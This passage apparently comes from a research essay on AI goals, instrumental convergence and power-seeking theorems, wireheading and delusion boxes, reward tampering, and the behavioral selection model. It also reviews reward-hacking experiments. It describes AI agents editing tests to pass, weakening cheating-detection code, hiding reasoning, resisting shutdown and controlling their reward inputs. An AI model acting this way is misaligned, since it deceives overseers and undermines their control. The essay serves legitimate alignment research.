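For an agent to have a world-state goal, its information about the world has to drive its output, as Othello-GPT's representation of the board does. If a probe can read the condition of the payroll program from the agent's activations, but no other part of the network uses that information, a goal about the program can't affect what the agent does. The agent also has to predict how each possible action would change the program's condition, and a representation of the present condition doesn't provide that.

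An agent doesn't strictly need a single consistent model to pursue a goal about the world. The taxi networks took good routes to their destinations on ordinary trips despite their impossible maps, and an agent with an equally patchy model could pursue such a goal in familiar conditions. But inconsistency makes the goal harder to specify. If the payroll agent has one estimate of correct pay for overtime tickets and another for holiday tickets, and they sometimes disagree, a short description of its goal can't simply refer to "correct pay". It must also specify which estimate to use or how to combine them. The 300-bit figure is therefore plausible only where the agent's model is consistent about the things the goal refers to. A squiggle goal would require much more consistency, because the agent would have to predict molecules over an enormous region. Experiments on boards, streets and web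 pages provide almost no evidence about whether networks can do that.

Even a complete and consistent world model wouldn't show that a network has a goal defined over it. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, and representing the board gave it no reason to prefer one board to another. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their agents also receive goals as inputs and pursue whichever one they are given, so the theorem doesn't show that training gives an agent a lasting goal of its own. An agent whose only goal is for the report to read "passed" also needs a good model of the program, because it has to predict which edits will change the test result. Finding such a model inside the payroll agent would therefore make both a goal about working software and a goal about the report easy to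 specify.

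## What each description predicts about seeking power

An agent's world model doesn't reveal its goal, so some theorists have tried to predict behaviour without knowing the goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining power or staying switched on. An agent whose goal is correct payslips and an agent whose goal is squiggles can both achieve more while they are running. How far the claim holds depends on which of the five kinds of thing the goal is a function of.

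### A utility function for every behaviour

One argument that advanced AI will pursue goals starts from coherence. Yudkowsky gave the example of a diner who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, losing money for nothing. Under some further assumptions, an agent that never wastes resources like this acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. It then seems easy to conclude that the agent will acquire whatever helps it.

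In 2018, Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this step fails. Every policy maximizes some utility function over input-output histories, even the policy of a robot that only twitches or an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither of them seeks power. Even the diner may be behaving coherently, if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. So saying that a superintelligence maximizes utility predicts nothing unless we restrict what the utility function can be.

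*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, claiming that coherence pushes agents toward pursuing goals. The most direct reply to Shah is that, on grounds of simplicity, an agent is unlikely to have a utility function that makes constant twitching optimal. Shah accepted that this works for an agent that cares about things, if those things are probably simple. But he thought it assumes the agent has goals, when the argument was supposed to derive them from the agent's intelligence.

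Another commenter doubted that an arbitrary policy could physically exist, because it would need a lookup table. A random policy that receives 50 yes-or-no inputs in a row needs a table with more than 10¹⁵ entries. This rules out random policies for any long task, but not the twitching robot, whose policy has a very short description.

### Counting histories

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, worked out how strongly different kinds of goal favour keeping options open. His results started from goals about states, and he later extended them to histories. (He calls inputs observations and outputs actions.)

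Suppose the payroll agent runs for three steps. At the first step it either shuts itself off or carries on. If it carries on, it adds a line to one of two log files at each of the two remaining steps, and its next input shows which file grew. Carrying on can therefore lead to four input histories, while shutting down leads to only one, in which every later input is blank. If each of these five histories gets a utility drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest, so carrying on is best with probability 4/5.

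Turner's theorems don't assume that utilities are random. Any five different utilities can be assigned to the five histories in 120 ways, and the shutdown history gets the highest one in 24 of them. So for any such goal, four fifths of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

The goal may also depend on outputs. Turner's model assumes that a switched-off agent still picks an action at every step, although its actions have no effect, so four sequences of outputs follow shutdown and four follow carrying on. Swapping the utilities of the two groups turns any goal that favours carrying on into one that favours shutdown, so the probability that a goal favours carrying on is 1/2. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals tends to look like random twitching.

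This even split requires the agent to keep producing outputs after shutdown. If shutdown stops the process completely, the split is again one history to four.

A goal about the final world state gives a third answer. If nothing in the world records the order in which the agent added its lines, the agent can reach three final states by carrying on: two lines in the first file, two in the second, or one in each.

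| What the goal is a function of | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after carrying on | Chance that carrying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final world states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Input histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Input-output histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The differences become enormous in longer tasks. In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies" and has no further influence on what it sees. If the image is 100 by 100 pixels, flipping the second pixel instead leaves 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ possible input histories, compared with one after flipping the first. For any goal over input histories, flipping the second pixel is therefore at least as good as flipping the first under at least 10¹⁹⁶ of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 rearrangements of that goal.

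The theorem also covers partial losses of control. Suppose flipping the first pixel leaves the agent alive but able to flip only two pixels from then on. The agent still has 2⁴⁹ possible input histories, but the alternative offers about 10¹⁸¹ times as many.

The tendency is much weaker for goals about states. With four pixels, staying alive leads to 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) input histories, but Turner counts only 16 final images, so his guarantee falls to 16/17. Only 8 of those images can appear at the last step, because every step flips exactly one pixel, and this lowers the guarantee to 8/9. Turner suggested that giving an ideal agent a random goal over input histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward for each state.

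An agent can have this tendency without maximizing anything. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli considered three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, with one on the left and two on the right. The best outcome is on the right in four of the six possible arrangements, and the worst is also on the right in four, so an agent that minimizes utility goes right as often as one that maximizes it.

A commenter on Turner's essay described a similar effect in chess programs that searched ahead and gave random scores to the positions they reached. Programs that searched deeper beat those that searched less. A branch with many positions is most likely to contain an extreme score, so the deeper programs chose moves that kept their pieces mobile. Even a goal based on random scores produced this behaviour, though chess programs are designed to look ahead and compare outcomes.

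### Which features a goal can depend on

Turner later explained these results by asking which features of an outcome a goal can depend on. His proofs rearrange utilities, so they apply only to a set of goals that includes the rearranged versions. Developers reward a few features they can observe, such as points in a game, rather than giving an AI a separate utility for each of a trillion states. Most rearrangements of such a reward are too irregular for anyone to specify.

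A goal over input-output histories can assign a different utility to each history, so the utilities of the two branches can always be swapped. If the goal ignores outputs, all four histories that follow shutdown have the same utility, so the swap is no longer possible and a tendency to seek power appears. If the goal depends only on the final state, most of the distinctions between the histories that follow carrying on also disappear, and the tendency weakens.

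Describing goals in less detail can also strengthen the prediction that an agent will seek power. In one of Turner's small grids, an agent can go left to two end states or right to three. If every state has its own utility, his theorem guarantees that at least half of the rearrangements of those utilities favour going right. If utility depends only on the shape drawn on a state, the agent can reach a triangle by going left or either a circle or a star by going right, and the guarantee rises to two thirds.

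In another grid, the only features are the agent's coordinates. The left path ends at (−1, −1) and the right path at (1, 1). An agent that puts negative weight on both coordinates goes left, and swapping the two weights doesn't change that, so the theorem gives no tendency toward either path.

The sign of the weights matters in more complex settings too. Turner considered an agent trained on a strategy game, where the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's resources at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects the agent to learn to gather that resource, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing.

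How much reason the payroll agent has to stay on depends on whether the feature it values can continue without it. If its goal is to receive the word "passed" as often as possible, it has a reason to stay on, because a switched-off agent receives nothing. It has less reason once the repair is done if its goal is that the program works for its users, provided that it trusts somebody else to look after the program.

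### Whether a preference for simple goals restores the tendency

These counts give every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but training may favour goals with short descriptions. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader asked whether the results would still hold if simpler utility functions were more probable, for instance in proportion to 2^(−K).

Shah at first thought something similar would hold. Suppose a goal favours shutdown and has N rearrangements that favour staying on. Each rearrangement could be written as the program for the original goal plus an instruction to rearrange it, which would add only a small constant to the length. Another commenter replied that the program also has to specify which rearrangement to use. Picking one out of N takes about log₂ N bits, which divides the probability of each by N. Together, the N rearrangements are then only about as probable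 as the original goal. The program must also describe the environment to find the right rearrangements. If that takes 100 bits, the probability falls by another factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Shah withdrew the claim. The objection shows that the number of rearrangements can't settle whether simple goals favour shutdown.

Turner argued that simplicity makes no qualitative difference for goals over input-output histories. A function that gives 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain step, and 0 otherwise, has a very short description. "Shut down at step 1" and "carry on at step 1" take the same number of bits, so this family of simple goals is evenly divided between shutting down and carrying on.

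In a separate discussion, the commenter who had objected to Shah's argument also challenged Turner. The commenter pointed out that any environment could be given a log that records every action and affects nothing else. Each series of actions would then lead to a different state, so by Turner's count the tendency to seek power would disappear even for goals about states. The commenter found this hard to believe, since few simple goals would mention such a small part of the world. Turner replied that the log is unusual because, unlike a security camera, it would keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion had destroyed the agent. He also thought many simple goals could refer to the log, for example by requiring it to begin with a particular series of actions. However, he expected the goals people actually give to AIs to have enough structure for instrumental convergence to appear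 in practice.

Both describe short goals, but training would discard many of those Turner lists. An agent whose only goal is to take one particular action at step 1 has no reason to repair anything, so it would score badly on payroll tickets. The remaining candidates are collections of habits, and goals that apply to many situations. If varied tasks make a goal about the world shorter than a long list of habits, the system again has a reason to stay switched on, which a system that needs only a few habits lacks.

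### Future states and the off switch

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, separates preferences about the state of the world after a plan is finished, or long after, from all other preferences. An agent that acts only on preferences about the world in ten years will look determined to achieve its goals, and an observer who doesn't know what it wants could still guess that it will seek power. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds will look much less like this, and one that cares only about what it is doing now, such as telling the truth, won't look like this at all.

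Byrnes applies this to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible AI doesn't disable its off switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks, but it also doesn't press the switch or talk anyone into pressing it. Researchers have tried to find a utility function that produces all this behaviour. Byrnes suspects that no workable one exists if it depends only on future states, because whether people can turn an AI off is a fact about what happens on the way to those states.

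Byrnes sketches an alternative, a paperclip maximizer that scores each plan on two concepts, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second concept covers the whole course of events. If it covered only the final outcome, the AI could take over now and hand power back later. A plan to remove the AI's own concern for human control would also score badly on this concept, so the AI would have a reason to keep that concern. Byrnes thinks such an AI could still invent things and make long-term plans, as people do while caring about more than results.

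One commenter objected that the future contains records of the past. If a logbook lists everything that happens, we can describe a preference about the history as a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied that an agent able to alter the logbook would do so, and that this is the behaviour to worry about. If the logbook were perfect, he would rather describe the agent as caring about the history.

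He made a similar point about physics. If the laws of nature are reversible, each state of the universe at a future time has exactly one possible past, so any ranking of histories is also a ranking of final states. But as a ranking of final states, a preference for telling the truth now would become an extremely complicated condition on the positions of atoms. Only the description over histories is short enough to use. Turner noted that an agent which sees the whole of a reversible world is in much the same position as one with a goal over input-output histories, so the tendency to seek power that he described disappears there too.

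A more practical worry is that the planning part of the AI will search for ways to fool whatever recognizes that humans are in control. Byrnes compared the AI to someone who wants to save the rainforest and would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had. She judges the plan by her own concept of saving the rainforest, so deceiving herself doesn't count as success. But he conceded that two people who both want to save the rainforest may disagree about strange cases, and each may then see the other as exploiting a flaw in the concept. He considers it an open question what the AI does where its concept of human control breaks down. His proposal removes the general reason to resist shutdown, but it relies on one learned concept in situations unlike those in training.

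Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to care only about future states. In a 2025 exchange, one commenter replied that Yudkowsky's essay on coherence always takes the agent's preferences as given, and even allows for someone who values the feeling of certainty while deciding. Another said that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover whole histories of the world, including its past, and cited his work on decision theory, in which an agent asks what the whole world is like given the choice that its reasoning produces. Byrnes thought decision theory was irrelevant because it is about how an agent can get what it wants, whether or not that lies in the future. He withdrew his claim about Yudkowsky but remained unconvinced.

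The second commenter also argued that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, somebody has to write down the utility function of an AI with preferences about more than the future, including how it trades paperclips against human control. Otherwise, one can imagine a different trade-off in each case without noticing that no single function gives all of them. The commenter expected a function with the desired properties to be complex, and therefore unlikely to come out of training. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one down.

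### From keeping options open to disempowering humanity

The counts don't involve people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe need the third claim, which is the strongest. In Turner's theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in that sense too.

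Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By Turner's theorem, most rearranged goals then favour going to Dreamland. The same thing happens in the three-step case if the switched-off agent can press one of three buttons at each remaining step and see it light up. There are then nine possible input histories after shutdown and four after carrying on, so shutdown is best with probability 9/13.

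Thorstad argues that if agents behaved like this, developers could make them safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The second possibility is more believable, and it fits Turner's work on features. If an agent's concepts don't distinguish one button from another, it has only one outcome after shutdown, however many an observer can count.

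His other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how likely it was to have different ones. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but the person is no more likely to commit a crime. We can only turn Turner's counts into probabilities if we know which goals training tends to produce.

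In 2023, Turner added a note calling his own essay on histories correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that trained policies are not optimal, and that a reward function is not a goal the system holds, because its usual role is to determine how training changes the network.

Thorstad also gives a positive reason for optimism, which is that language models understand human morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about its goals, because it only shows how the model answers a familiar kind of question, and any agent that wanted people's trust would answer the same way.

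An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, discussed in Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, bears more directly on squiggles. In their model, an agent adds up utility over separate regions of the universe, much as Ngo's formula does over small volumes. The agent will strip a region of its resources whenever this gains it more utility elsewhere than it loses in that region. In the simplest version, each region holds bits, and the agent maximizes the number of 1s, weighted by region. It gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If a 1 counts for 1 where humans live and for 2 elsewhere, each transfer out of the human region leaves the agent better off by 1 at every later step.

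Thorstad objects that nothing in the model makes the weight on the human region low, so designers could set it high and resources would then flow towards people. But the weight measures how much the agent values 1s in that region, not how much it values what the people there want. An agent with a high weight would still rearrange people's surroundings to hold as many 1s as possible, as a squiggle maximizer would with squiggles. If a goal already has this form, the prediction about resources doesn't require counting rearrangements, though it does assume that the agent can carry out such plans.

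## Telling a goal about the world from a goal about the inputs

Suppose someone doesn't know whether the payroll agent's goal is that the program works (call this W) or that the report reads "passed" (call this R). They watch the agent handle tickets and record what it does on each one as d₁, d₂ and so on. If its behaviour on one ticket doesn't affect its behaviour on the next, the odds of the two goals after n tickets are

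P(W)/P(R) × P(d₁|W)/P(d₁|R) × … × P(dₙ|W)/P(dₙ|R).

As long as the test report is accurate, both goals lead to the same patch. Every factor after the prior odds is then 1, so even a million tickets don't change the odds. Only the prior can make one goal more likely than the other, and it depends on what training favours, such as short functions.

A ticket on which the goals conflict does change the odds. Suppose an agent with goal W would repair the program on 99% of such tickets and an agent with goal R on 10%. Each repair then multiplies the odds in favour of W by 9.9. It would take 73 repairs in a row to offset the invented 240-bit advantage that the shorter goal had earlier.

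### An agent that can write its own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which the two goals conflict completely. It puts a "delusion box" between an agent modelled on AIXI and its environment. Each of the agent's outputs has two parts. One acts on the environment, and the other is a program d that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. If the environment sends e, the agent receives d(e). At first d changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that prints "passed" forever.

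Ring and Orseau consider four agents. The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its input. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least p per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

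p > 1/(2 − r),

if not sooner. If ordinary work earns an average of 0.8, this happens when the agent is about 83% sure that the box exists.

The second agent has a one-time goal defined by its inputs, and it values the goal half as much for each step of delay. If the box can produce the right inputs in two steps and honest work takes five, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2⁻³, or 12.5%. The third agent wants to predict its next input correctly, which it can do by making the box print something predictable. Both of these agents replace what they would have learned about the world with inputs of their own. The reinforcement-learning agent only needs to change the reward, so it can still see everything else.

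The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which Ring and Orseau define as preferring histories it had assigned a low probability. It gains little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so they argue that it won't use the box all the time. But its goal is also a function of input-output histories, so an agent can leave the box alone without having a goal about the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Its reward is already fixed at 1, and only a change to its code could lower it. They argue for most of these results without fully proving them.

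### Computing the goal from a model of the world

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that doesn't begin with a fixed utility function. As *Value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of his design, explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it from its history of inputs and outputs. It can score a possible future history h by

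Σ P(U|h) U(h),

where the sum runs over all the utility functions U that it considers possible. Inputs now count as evidence about what the agent should value, and a reward of 1 has no value in itself.

This makes the goal depend on the rule for updating P(U|h). Suppose the payroll agent thinks the engineer is equally likely to want correct pay or passing tests. It expects to score 0.6 if the engineer wants correct pay and 1 if the engineer wants passing tests, so its expected score is 0.8. If it can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "passing tests", and its rule treats that answer as evidence, its expected score rises to 1. A better rule would give no weight to an answer the agent had arranged. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

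Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, kept the utility function fixed but applied it to a model that the agent learns. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, which is the program q with the highest value of P(h|q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length. It then considers the sequences of hidden states z that the model might have gone through, and scores its history by

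u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q) U(h, z).

If U is 1 when the payroll program works and 0 when it doesn't, then u(h) is the probability that the program works, given everything the agent has received and done. After an honest repair, a "passed" report might raise this probability to 0.95. After the agent disables the test, the same report might leave it at 0.2, because h includes the command that disabled the test. Hibbard compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world, so changing what he sees wouldn't make him think they were better off.

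*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a small example with three hidden binary variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they matched, except that it flips at random 1% of the time. The agent normally sees s and v, but it has a delusion box that lets it replace both with digits it chooses. It scores a point whenever one of its outputs matches r, the variable it can't see.

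The two visible digits usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two binary variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce this cycle by themselves, and the agent has to add a third variable, r, to its model. Its goal refers to r. With the box off, the agent knows r exactly because it saw s one step earlier. If it used the box on that step, it must predict s instead, and its chance of scoring falls to 99%. The errors accumulate if it keeps using the box. False inputs don't change r, so the agent gains nothing from them.

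Formally, u(h) is still a utility function over input-output histories, so we can't tell whether a goal is about the world from the type of argument its final formula takes. A goal is about the world if its score depends on an estimate of something outside the agent. Some of these outside facts may be impossible to learn. If two possible worlds send the agent the same inputs whatever it does, and its goal calls for different actions in each, the agent can't learn from experience which action is right.

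### What can still go wrong inside the model

Hibbard's design faces the pointers problem because someone has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Designers might supply a description or pictures of what they care about, and the agent then looks for a matching structure in its model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps exploring. It could also pick the structure that represents the test result instead of the one that represents correct pay, since examples of successful repairs would match both if the two agreed throughout training.

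*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This reply is fair for errors that affect ordinary tasks, but less convincing for the payroll agent. That agent's model can be accurate enough for every task in training while its variable for correct pay is wrong only when somebody edits a test.

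A utility function defined over world states can still be an input goal, written as a goal about a small part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function whose value in any state is the reward the agent receives there, after any self-delusion. This is a function of the state, since the state includes the delusion, but it is highest when the agent has fixed its reward at 1. Hibbard's result requires a utility function that depends only on the parts of the state other than the delusion.

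An agent that learns what people value can also change what they value. It could persuade the engineer to stop caring about overtime and then satisfy her easily. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes evaluating outcomes by the values people hold at a different time, such as before the agent began to influence them. The model then has to keep a record of those earlier values and apply them to situations people hadn't considered.

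### Two explanations of the same rewards

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out for itself that its reward and the outcome can diverge. Cohen went through the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

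They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as a reward. The displayed number is always right, which removes the problem of measuring what people care about. The agent can still explain its past rewards in two ways. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

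The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is false. The agent's best plan is then to use all available resources to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering, for as long as possible. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

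Cohen lists six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty, including by making sacrifices to get useful information. It must not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one, and experiments must require little sacrifice. It must also have some way to gain the power it needs, and be able to beat less capable opponents that try to stop it.

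Some invented numbers show how the first four work together. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step for improving the world and 1 per step for controlling the camera. It gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and a test would reduce its reward by one unit. The test gains an average of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per remaining step, so it is worth doing if more than 200 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, more than two billion steps must remain. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may never find the test worthwhile, and Cohen accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such agents.

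He also makes an exception for a program that only plays chess, because "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a model with a planet, a computer on it and people who could tamper with the computer. The payroll agent already has to model computers and test reports, so the proximal model adds few extra bits. The simplicity of the intended goal gives less protection against the proximal model as an agent gets better at modeling the world.

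The interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the signal for "doesn't count" is itself an input. The proximal model needs only a small addition, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has sent that signal. He thought enough additions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and that it would be worth finding out whether this could work. Another suggestion was that the agent might simply write a 1 into the memory that holds its reward. Cohen answered that people might then switch the agent off, so it would still have a reason to stop them.

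Another objection is Turner's point that a reward function is not itself a goal the system holds. One interviewer compared training to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog has to learn what the breeder is looking for. Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also doubted that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to get it.

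The video-game reply works for systems that learn what to do from a signal that arrives during the task. For the payroll agent, that signal would be the test report and the ticket. The reward in training typically arrives after the task and changes the network's parameters, and the deployed agent may never receive one. Even when a signal does arrive during the task, an agent can interpret the piece of paper in two ways. An agent built to maximize reward learns that the camera is what counts. But de Font Reaulx argues in slides from 2026 that reward signals should be understood as information about what is valuable, not as what makes it valuable. An agent that treats its reward this way learns from the paper only that the camera can be wrong, so it has no reason to hold up the paper again. Cohen's argument therefore shows what agents built to maximize reward would do, but leaves open whether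 training produces them.

### Motives that training can't separate

The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research in December 2025, addresses that question without assuming that AIs want reward. It considers cognitive patterns, which are any parts of an AI's computation that influence its actions. A pattern's actions can cause training to keep the pattern, so that it still has influence when people use the AI. The model predicts that the patterns whose actions do the most to cause this are the most likely to survive.

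Several very different motives can survive selection in training. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. A schemer wants power later for some other purpose, and gets selected as a way to gain that power. A kludge is a mixture of habits and narrower aims that happened to do well in training, such as writing code that works only for the cases in the tests. If only one way of behaving gives the best chance of being selected, ideal examples of all three behave the same way throughout training.

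Suppose training sometimes gives the payroll agent full marks for an edited test. The table adds an agent whose goal is for the program to work.

| Motive | An edited test earns full marks | Nobody scores the patch |
|---|---|---|
| To get reward | Edits the test | Has nothing to gain, so its behaviour is hard to predict |
| To have power later | Edits the test, so that training keeps it | Does whatever it expects to bring power |
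| Habits that training rewarded | Edits the test | Probably edits the test again |
| To make the program work | Repairs the program, sometimes for a lower score | Repairs the program |

Only the last agent behaves differently from the others in training, and training works against it whenever a repair scores lower than an edit. So seeing an AI cheat rules out very little. The difference between a reward-seeker and a bundle of habits matters because a more capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including ones nobody had seen in training, whereas a bundle of habits would be unlikely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently.

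In a later clarification, the author says reflection is the model's most important omission. An AI that thinks about what it wants may change its motives, and this could matter more than selection. The author compares this to the way culture explains much of what people want beyond what evolution selected for, and expects AI motives to keep changing during use as systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with each other. If so, a correct account of the motives produced by training could become outdated. Ngo's argument about systematizing goals relies on this kind of change.

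### Experiments in which the report and the repair conflict

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by changing the tests in standard programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, made from repairs to real software.

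The effect of the prompt makes it less clear that this behaviour comes from an input goal, though it looks that way. When the researchers told the model to stop and report any test that contradicted the instructions, its cheating on a set of shorter tasks fell from more than 80% to about 1%. It fell much less on the repairs to real software. An agent that wanted only the word "passed" would have had no reason to cheat less in either case. The results fit better with a system that uses the prompt to work out what the user wants, or with habits that different wording triggers.

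METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% at a larger set of software tasks. In the first set, the model could usually see the whole scoring program. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how much of the scoring program a model can see, though the tasks differed in other ways too. When METR described one of these cases to o3 and asked whether the behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so the model could tell the intended outcome from the score. Both a goal about the outcome and a deliberate plan to exploit the score would require this ability.

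An experiment at Anthropic came closer to separating behaviour from motive. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about how to cheat on tests, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. After it learned to cheat, the model also did harmful things that the training had never rewarded. When asked to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of trials. In another version, the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

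The two versions behaved the same way in training but differently afterwards, which is possible under the behavioral selection model. Neither result fits an agent that only ever cared about test reports, since weakening the detection code gained it nothing. The change in wording seems to have affected what the model learned about the kind of system it was, though the experiment doesn't show how the model represented this.

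In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### What a decisive test would need

A test has to change the signal and the outcome separately. For the payroll agent, researchers could prepare some tickets on which a correct repair makes the report read "failed", and others on which a faulty patch makes it read "passed". They would also have to check that the agent understands the difference, for example by having it predict next month's payslips after each patch. If it wrongly believes the faulty patch works, choosing that patch is a mistake and isn't evidence about its goal.

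The tickets have to be unfamiliar as well. An agent that often edited tests in training may edit another out of habit, so the quickest way to a "passed" report should be something it has never done before. If the agent finds and uses a new way to get the report, even though this leaves the program worse, that is much better evidence for an input goal than another edited test. Removing the score is a useful comparison, because an agent whose only goal is the score then has no reason to prefer either patch.

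It is harder to control what the agent believes about its situation. An agent that wants reward, or wants to gain power later, will repair the program if it suspects the researchers are checking. Researchers can vary the signs that a ticket is a test and see whether the behaviour changes, but they can't be sure they have removed every sign.

Asking the agent about its goal doesn't avoid this, since an agent that only wants people's trust will give the same answer as one that wants the program to work. An agent that is only a bundle of habits may also give that answer, because training rewarded it. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers can also omit what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, trained models in environments where the input contained a hint to an incorrect answer that earned a reward. The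 models followed the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the environments their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Looking inside the network would provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to reveal. As in the Othello experiments, researchers could change the network's representation of whether the program works while leaving its representation of the report alone, and then do the reverse. If only the first change affects which patch the agent picks, its choice depends on its estimate of whether the program works. They would need to repeat this on tickets where the report doesn't match whether the program works, because an agent with goal R also uses that estimate to predict what the tests will report.

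Even a long series of such results would leave some goals indistinguishable, such as "the program works" and "the program works, unless a certain string arrives", because the string may never come up in the tests.

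## Evidence on whether goals get simpler with capability

Ngo predicted a trend, so a test of his prediction has to measure the goals of weaker and stronger systems in the same way. Suppose researchers put the same questions to a weak model and a strong one. For each model they look for the goal U that makes this total as small as possible:

K(U) − Σₜ log₂ P(dₜ|U),

where dₜ is the model's choice on question t. As in two-part compression, the first term is the length of the goal and the second is the number of bits needed to record the choices given the goal. The prediction holds if the strong model's goal is shorter and predicts its choices at least as well. A short goal alone isn't enough, because "every outcome is equally good" is very short and predicts nothing. The researchers also have to measure both goals in the same stated language.

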